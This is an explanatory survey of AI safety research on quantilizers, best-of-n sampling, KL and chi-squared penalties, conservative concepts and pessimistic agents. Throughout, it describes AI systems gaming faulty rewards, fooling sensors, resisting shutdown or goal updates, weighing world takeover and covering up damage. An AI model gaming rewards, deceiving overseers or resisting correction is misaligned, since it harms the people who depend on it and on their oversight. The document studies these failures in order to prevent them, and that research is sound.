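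The base distribution may also contain nothing good enough. Yudkowsky noted that if a good long-run future is very unlikely as things stand, a quantilizer would tend to fail to achieve it. Impact measures have a similar problem with pivotal acts.

Armstrong described several ways a quantilizer can fail. Sometimes every high-scoring action is harmful, so any agent that pursues the score does badly. If *q* is too large, most of the selected actions are mediocre, and if it is too small, only the harmful extremes remain. He considered picking from actions whose scores are within a certain percentage of the best, but this makes the harmful extremes harder to avoid. He also suggested making sure that a safe plan exists. Designers who want one paperclip could cap the score at one and leave the AI some simple machinery for melting and stretching steel. Many safe plans would then probably score close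 to the maximum. This should help with paperclips, but it is much harder to arrange for a task that people don't already know how to do.

Another critic argued that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a very small output. If *q* = 1/1,024, about one strategy in 1,024 on a fixed pseudo-random list is good enough for the quantilizer. A maximizer can point to one of these using about ten bits, plus a constant number of bits to describe the list, and perform about as well as the quantilizer. Researchers at MIRI already doubted that restricting an AI's output would make it safe, so the critic considered quantilizers a failure.

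The argument shows that the two agents score about equally well, but whether they are equally dangerous depends on the list. If the list contains things a person might do, ten bits can only select one of about a thousand human actions. The critic had in mind a richer set of strategies, including typing a short program into a computer, and a few bits could be enough to select something very powerful from that set. The objection is therefore strong when the base distribution makes short programs likely, which can happen when an AI learns the distribution by imitating people.

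### Tests on human demonstrations

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divided what designers want into an explicit score and an implicit part they never wrote down. If the implicit part can make an action much worse than its score suggests but only slightly better, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If the implicit part can make actions better or worse without limit, only copying the demonstrations has any guarantee. If the implicit part can do only limited damage, either copying or maximizing is best.

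Carey then tested quantilizers on three games with faulty scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded the car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward and staying upright. In Video Pinball, players could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. Neural networks learned to copy the best-scoring fraction of the human games, out of 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

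In all three games, the maximizers exploited the score and the quantilizers beat them on the true measure. Compared with copying all the human games, a top-1% quantilizer did clearly better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. Carey's summary that quantilization outperformed the baselines is therefore too generous. The theory offered a guarantee only in Pinball. One likely difficulty is the small amount of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

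### Aiming for a target

The SatisfIA project replaced random selection with a more deliberate choice. Its agents try to meet a constraint, or "aspiration", instead of maximizing anything, as *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* explains. For example, a robot might have to deliver ten parcels on average. Before each move, the algorithm in *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* sets new targets that are still achievable and average out to the current one. If ten was achievable at the start, the expected result is ten. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to goals that involve several quantities.

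Many plans can meet the same target, so the designers can use separate safety criteria to choose between them. One of the project's researchers doubted that plain quantilizing would be enough, because unsafe ways to reach a goal might not be rare. He suggested preferring plans that give the agent little power, perhaps using attainable utility preservation (AUP). A reader objected that an AI aiming for only a few trillion paperclips might still get rid of people who could switch it off. The researcher agreed that aspirations don't solve such conflicts. Most of the safety would have to come from the separate criteria, which have the same problems as existing impact measures.

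### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling, which is already used with language models, is close to a quantilizer. A model produces *n* answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if the model produces it, so no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely as it would be if the model produced only one. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n* has the same cap.

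*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how likely the original model is to produce it and on the number of draws. If 1 answer in 10,000 fools the scorer completely, best-of-100 returns such an answer about 1% of the time and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time. The benefit of more draws grows much more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true quality follows a bell curve, the best of *N* answers is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Increasing the draws from 100 to 10,000 raises this limit only from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations.

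*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in robot control. With more candidates, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too optimistic. The researchers tried a softer rule that spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates out of 75. The unsteered robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. Some settings of the softer rule improved on that by about 8 to 9 points, but the softest setting lost most of the gain. No setting was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of scoring error. Armstrong had similarly warned that *q* could be too large or too small.

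### Penalties for leaving a base model

Developers also train language models to earn high scores while penalizing them for drifting away from a base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / p(a) ),

where P is now the trained model and p the base model. The unit is the nat. This resembles quantilizing, but it limits an average where a quantilizer limits every action. Suppose a harmful action has a base probability of one in a billion and the trained model takes it 1% of the time. The action is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. A top-1% quantilizer would take it at most once in ten million choices.

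*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this gap can make the penalty useless. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are relatively common, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with a KL divergence close to zero and be no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, the penalty works. Two publicly available scoring models appeared to be light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text that one of them scored too highly, but producing the best example 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are only partly reassuring, because the researchers did not think the errors were unrelated to the true value.

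Kwa and colleagues obtained a similar result for an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random from everything above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have heavy enough tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base distribution's average, so in this model making *q* very small wastes effort but does no harm.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identified a problem with the base model itself. A model that has learned to imitate people cannot be sure what they would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. An ideal imitator also favours simple explanations, so it gives some weight to the rule that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then start maximizing the reward. If this rule takes 20 extra bits to write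 down, it keeps about a millionth of the probability, and more data on ordinary behaviour doesn't rule it out. A trained agent can find and amplify this possibility. The objection about short programs therefore applies to quantilizers too. If people would never do something but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a top-1% quantilizer could do it 10% of the time.

The researchers looked for this effect in Mixtral, a language model that played a teacher and received rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a total allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher was sometimes silent. Another language model judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version. The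 silence was not catastrophic, and it isn't an example of a simple plan that follows from maximizing the reward. But an allowance of 10 nats is enough to make something 22,000 times as likely, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations had a teacher like this.

They propose keeping several plausible models of the person and giving each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If one of the models is correct, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. Nobody knew how to do this efficiently.

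*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a different penalty that can also help, the chi-squared divergence. It averages the ratio P/p instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1. For the one-in-a-billion action above, it is about 100,000, while for a top-1% quantilizer it is at most 99. The paper also compared how often agents reach particular situations, because small changes in each action can add up. In one test, giving a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin each time eventually produced dangerous glucose levels. Quantilizers have the same difficulty with repeated choices.

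The researchers tested the penalties on five tasks with faulty scores. In a traffic simulation, for example, an agent rewarded for average speed blocked the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could go faster. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
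| Pandemic controls | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the language model, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing situations. The chi-squared penalty did best on all five tasks in this comparison, and the gain was largest where small changes build up. Each result uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which designers of a real system usually couldn't measure, though the chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of weights.

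### Risk-averse AIs

A proposal from a research nonprofit, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), would make each extra dollar worth less to an AI than the last, so that a modest payment is more attractive than a gamble on taking over the world. If *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, its utility is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means more aversion to risk. With α = 0.01, even the whole universe is worth at most 1. A 50% chance of a successful takeover is therefore worth 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, a promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

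This does not make the AI mild. It still maximizes expected utility, and like the agent with one pink car to paint, it would put great effort into slightly raising its chance of success. An AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty instead of waiting for a larger payment it might not get. If it is almost sure that a takeover would succeed, no believable promise will stop it. Forethought expects the method to help mainly with earlier AIs that are less sure of winning. When asked about quantilizers, one of the proposal's authors replied on Forethought's newsletter that training one was still an open problem.

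## Conservative concepts and conservative plans

A quantilizer stays close to ordinary behaviour by choosing its actions from a base distribution. Conservatism applies similar caution to the goal. The AI learns what counts as success from examples, and accepts only things that closely resemble them.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with a numerical example. Someone has a category in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these answers, but some include more numbers than others.

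| Rule | Numbers admitted between 1 and 100 |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A conservative concept is a fairly simple category that fits the labelled examples and admits as few other things as possible. Given four examples, Yudkowsky chose the odd numbers or the primes from 3 to 19, and rejected a bare list of the four because it isn't simple. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, doubted that the list was really more complex than the rule about primes. A learner has to define "prime" before it can use the word, and she thought four examples were too few to justify that. Her point implies that the most conservative simple rule depends on which ideas the AI already has, and these will change as it learns.

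A wide category is dangerous when an AI searches it for extreme examples. An early proposal was to train an AI on pictures of smiling faces, so that it would learn to make people happy. The simplest concept that fits the pictures might also include tiny smiley faces made of molecules, and an AI could make far more of those than of real smiles. A conservative concept might include only the smiles of people who feel pleasure. Yudkowsky thought this was closer to what the designers wanted but not a solution, since the AI might still produce the smiles by giving people heroin.

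### The burrito problem

The burrito problem is to get a Task AGI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose the designers show it five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't mention poison, because no example requires it. If the designers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as a bad example, the AI might avoid botulinum but not ricin. If they add ricin too, it might still use radioactive iodine. With this method, the designers have to think of every poison before the AI does.

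A conservative AI would instead look for a narrow rule that fits the five good burritos. None of them contains poison, so the rule may exclude poisons that the designers have never heard of. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that differs from the others in its exact arrangement of molecules. The protection also depends on which features the AI uses to describe burritos. If it uses only shape and colour, even a very narrow rule will admit a poisoned one.

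For this reason the concept has to cover the burrito itself and not its image. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical on camera, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to draw the boundary around the objects that caused its images. Christiano gave a real example he had heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot held the block far from the slot, in a position that made it look on camera as if it were inside. Christiano thought the researchers had fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints. That solves the problem for one robot, but a more capable AI could find ways to fool the extra sensors too.

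### Conservative plans

The same idea applies to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, rather than build nanomachines to assemble it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI watches human players run around in a computer game and then has to design an agent that moves a box across a room. The AI could make the agent fly, but a conservative AI has it walk, because the players did.

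This could provide a second line of defence if an impact measure has a loophole. A plan to turn all available matter into pink cars probably includes a step such as taking stars apart for materials, which is unlike anything people have approved.

An unusual method is sometimes better. For example, nanomachines might make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen could. The AI could then flag that step and ask the user before taking it. This makes conservatism less restrictive, but people would again have to check the AI's plans, which is difficult, and they might not understand the dangerous step.

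Yudkowsky worried that a powerful search might find something dangerous inside a narrow category. If five example burritos vary slightly in hundreds of ways, a new burrito could stay within the normal range on every one of them and still combine the extremes in a way that no example did. He suggested that the AI could treat an item as exceptional if it was the only conservative one with some special property the search was looking for. But any item the AI plans to make is special in that the AI chose it, so a careless version of this test would reject everything.

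### Is this just a cautious classifier?

One reader of the page asked whether a conservative concept was simply the output of a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is supposed to avoid them, so the description left out how. The examples may be ambiguous in ways that the designers haven't noticed. In that case the AI doesn't have the information to work out what they meant, and can only stay very close to what they approved. A later comment nevertheless turned the reader's idea into a quantity for the classifier to minimize:

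loss = 100(1 − λ) × FP + (1 − λ) × FN + λ × C.

FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives, C is a penalty for complexity, and λ sets its weight. The formula penalizes wrongly accepting something 100 times as heavily as wrongly rejecting it.

The number example shows why this isn't enough. All four rules classify all seven examples correctly, so FP and FN are zero and multiplying by 100 has no effect. The rules differ only in their complexity penalty, which is lowest for "all odd numbers", the least conservative rule in the table. The formula would need another term for how much a rule admits beyond the examples. Yudkowsky's reply was therefore right, although he didn't provide that term either.

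Christiano (2016) thought it mattered whether anyone could check that something is a burrito. If nobody can, the designers are relying on the AI to extend the word "burrito" as they intended, and he felt hopeless about that. But if they have a process that can determine, given enough time, whether something is a burrito, they can reward the AI according to the result. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the AI can then earn high rewards by learning it and making only definite burritos, so the designers don't need to add conservatism themselves.

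Yudkowsky was puzzled by this, because generalizing cautiously from a few burritos seemed much easier than defining an ideal test for them. He also asked what would stop the AI from seizing control of the judge, or using a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each check as the maker uses on a burrito, and total resource use rises by only half. He wasn't certain that this would work, and called it the biggest open problem for his approach. Checking 1% of burritos should be enough to train away common mistakes, but it gives much less assurance against rare, fatal ones.

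Christiano also suggested making the thing most *likely* to be a burrito, which may be quite different from the most burrito-like thing. In the number example, this approach favours 7 over 21, because 7 fits every rule except the bare list, while 21 fits only "all odd numbers". The approach still requires a good range of guesses about what the designers meant.

### Screwdrivers and learners that ask

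*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) restated the problem for machine learning researchers. In its example, an AI sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver, ideally a fairly average one. The simplest concept of a screwdriver might include extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest concept includes only the 10,000 examples, and the AI can't copy any of those exactly.

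The obvious method is to train a classifier and then make whatever it most confidently labels a screwdriver. This tends to produce adversarial examples, objects that the classifier confidently gets wrong, because the training data contain few of the strange objects that such a search turns up. Designers can add some of these objects with correct labels, but people may find them hard to judge, and the neural networks of the time still had further adversarial examples after such training. Another method trains one network to make objects and a second to tell them from real examples. The second network may be so accurate that the AI can never make a screwdriver that passes, for example because it doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the originals.

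Taylor and colleagues also suggested defining a conservative concept as everything that is *unambiguously* a positive example. This definition connects conservative concepts to another problem on Yudkowsky's list, noticing when examples are ambiguous. Arbital's *inductive ambiguity* uses an old fable about a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognize brightness. Asking the user more questions doesn't necessarily help. An AI that already believes the category is "bright pictures" might show the user meaningless patterns of medium brightness. The user says they aren't tanks, and the AI concludes that tanks need even brighter light.

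A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner asks better questions. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it says "don't know" and asks a person. If it is considering all the number rules except the bare list, it accepts 7, rejects 8 and asks about 9 and 21. Under certain conditions, such a learner makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But researchers had efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees hold only if one hypothesis in the set is correct.

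Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category united by something other than people's intuitions. They could say that a conservative concept is neither as small nor as simple as possible, but they had to rely on intuition to choose the right point in between. If only intuition unites the cases, there may be no general formula, and designers would have to decide separately for screwdrivers and burritos which differences matter.

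### Finding several concepts at once

One question on Arbital's page on ambiguity was whether one could block the concept that an AI had already learned and see if it could learn a different one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) built something similar, called DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Suppose every training picture of a cow has grass in it and every picture of a camel has sand. A classifier could then learn to recognize either the animals or the backgrounds. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must label the training pictures correctly, but the method also pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on new, unlabelled pictures. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't be enough, because two heads could use the same feature and give opposite answers.

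DivDis then finds the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and a person labels a few of them. DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. In tests where a misleading feature matched the labels perfectly during training, DivDis did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two methods that retrained a network with 128 such labels.

This is good evidence that a system can find an ambiguity that its designers didn't point out. But DivDis needs unlabelled pictures of the new setting in advance, and a designer who can't imagine molecular smiley faces won't have pictures of them. DivDis also ends by choosing one head, which can still have strange edge cases. Accepting only what all the heads accept would be closer to conservatism, but it would reject more good examples.

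### Whitelists

In 2018 Turner applied a conservative approach to side effects. His agent has a whitelist of changes it has seen in approved examples, and receives a penalty for causing any other kind of change. It assigns probabilities to what each object might be. If an action turns a probable vase into a probable heap of fragments, the penalty depends on how much probability has moved. Designers don't have to think of every kind of damage, and if they leave a harmless change off the list, the agent usually just misses an opportunity.

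Turner tested this in 100 random grid worlds of up to 5 by 5 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelist agent finished every world without breaking any. At the highest noise level, it failed to finish as many as 10 worlds.

The penalty relies on the agent dividing the world into the right objects. Wiping a hard drive with a magnet carries no penalty, because the drive is still a hard drive. An agent that comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles may no longer count pulling up the floor as a change. The penalty also covers changes that other people cause, so the agent has an incentive to prevent those changes or lock objects away. An impact measure that uses the starting state as its baseline creates a similar incentive.

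Turner wanted people to be able to extend the whitelist later, without the agent caring whether they approved an extension. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses the more general problem that an AI with a partly learned goal has a reason to resist further changes to it. Hudson's method converts nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, using the agent's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent an update without penalty. This would make a badly drawn boundary easier to correct, though it doesn't keep a goal close to its examples.

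### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, obtained cautious behaviour without defining a narrow category. Their agent keeps many models of how the world might work, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. The following example uses invented rewards.

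| Plan | Model A (60%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Average | Worst of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Use nanomachines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes its average reward uses nanomachines. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent considers models A and B and cooks instead. With β = 0.5, it considers only A and uses the nanomachines.

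The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. It is more likely to do this when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's own worst-case estimate, and it always does so if every plan's worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, imagine a model that matches the real world exactly, except that all rewards stop forever once the event occurs. Until then, no observation can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model under consideration and sees a worst case of zero in any plan that causes the event. The probability that the agent ever causes it first is at most

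(1 − β) / w,

where *w* is the probability that the agent originally gave to this model. If *w* is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be above 0.99999999.

The designers don't need to describe the event or even be able to recognize it, which is what Yudkowsky wanted for unknown poisons. But the proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the event isn't too complex for those models to detect. The proof applies equally to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of disaster would probably also leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter had no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, because the calculation is feasible only with very simple models.

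### Yudkowsky's 2022 list

Yudkowsky returned to these ideas in 2022, in a list of corrigibility principles for building a limited AI in a hurry. Corrigibility roughly means that an AI lets people correct it and switch it off. He wrote the list for an online novel with a character from dath ilan, a more careful civilization. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), Yudkowsky said that, as far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except quantilization and myopia (considering only short-term results).

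All three Arbital proposals are among the fourteen principles summarized in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a repost of the list. Mild optimization now applies to every part of the AI. Low impact allows only the effects that go with almost any reasonable way of doing the task. In 2015, Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could define a similar test, and he still thought this one was much easier to name than to express in mathematics. Conservatism means using an ordinary banana, if one will do, rather than a genetically engineered one.

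He also partly answered his old worry about searching inside a narrow category. The AI should choose an unsurprising solution but not the *least* surprising one, because anything at that extreme may be strange in other ways. Conservatism therefore needs mild optimization too. A separate entry on whitelisting gives the general rule that boundaries should be defined by what is allowed instead of what is forbidden.

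Christiano objected that a list of desirable properties was the wrong level for thinking about the problem. He wanted to know what about an AI's training or operation would make it corrigible. He imagined an AI that breaks a vase while cleaning someone's house. Admitting it earns a good rating and a clumsy cover-up earns a bad one, but a perfect cover-up earns the best rating because the owner never notices. Christiano saw the task as understanding what separates the honest AI from the successful liar when both get good ratings.
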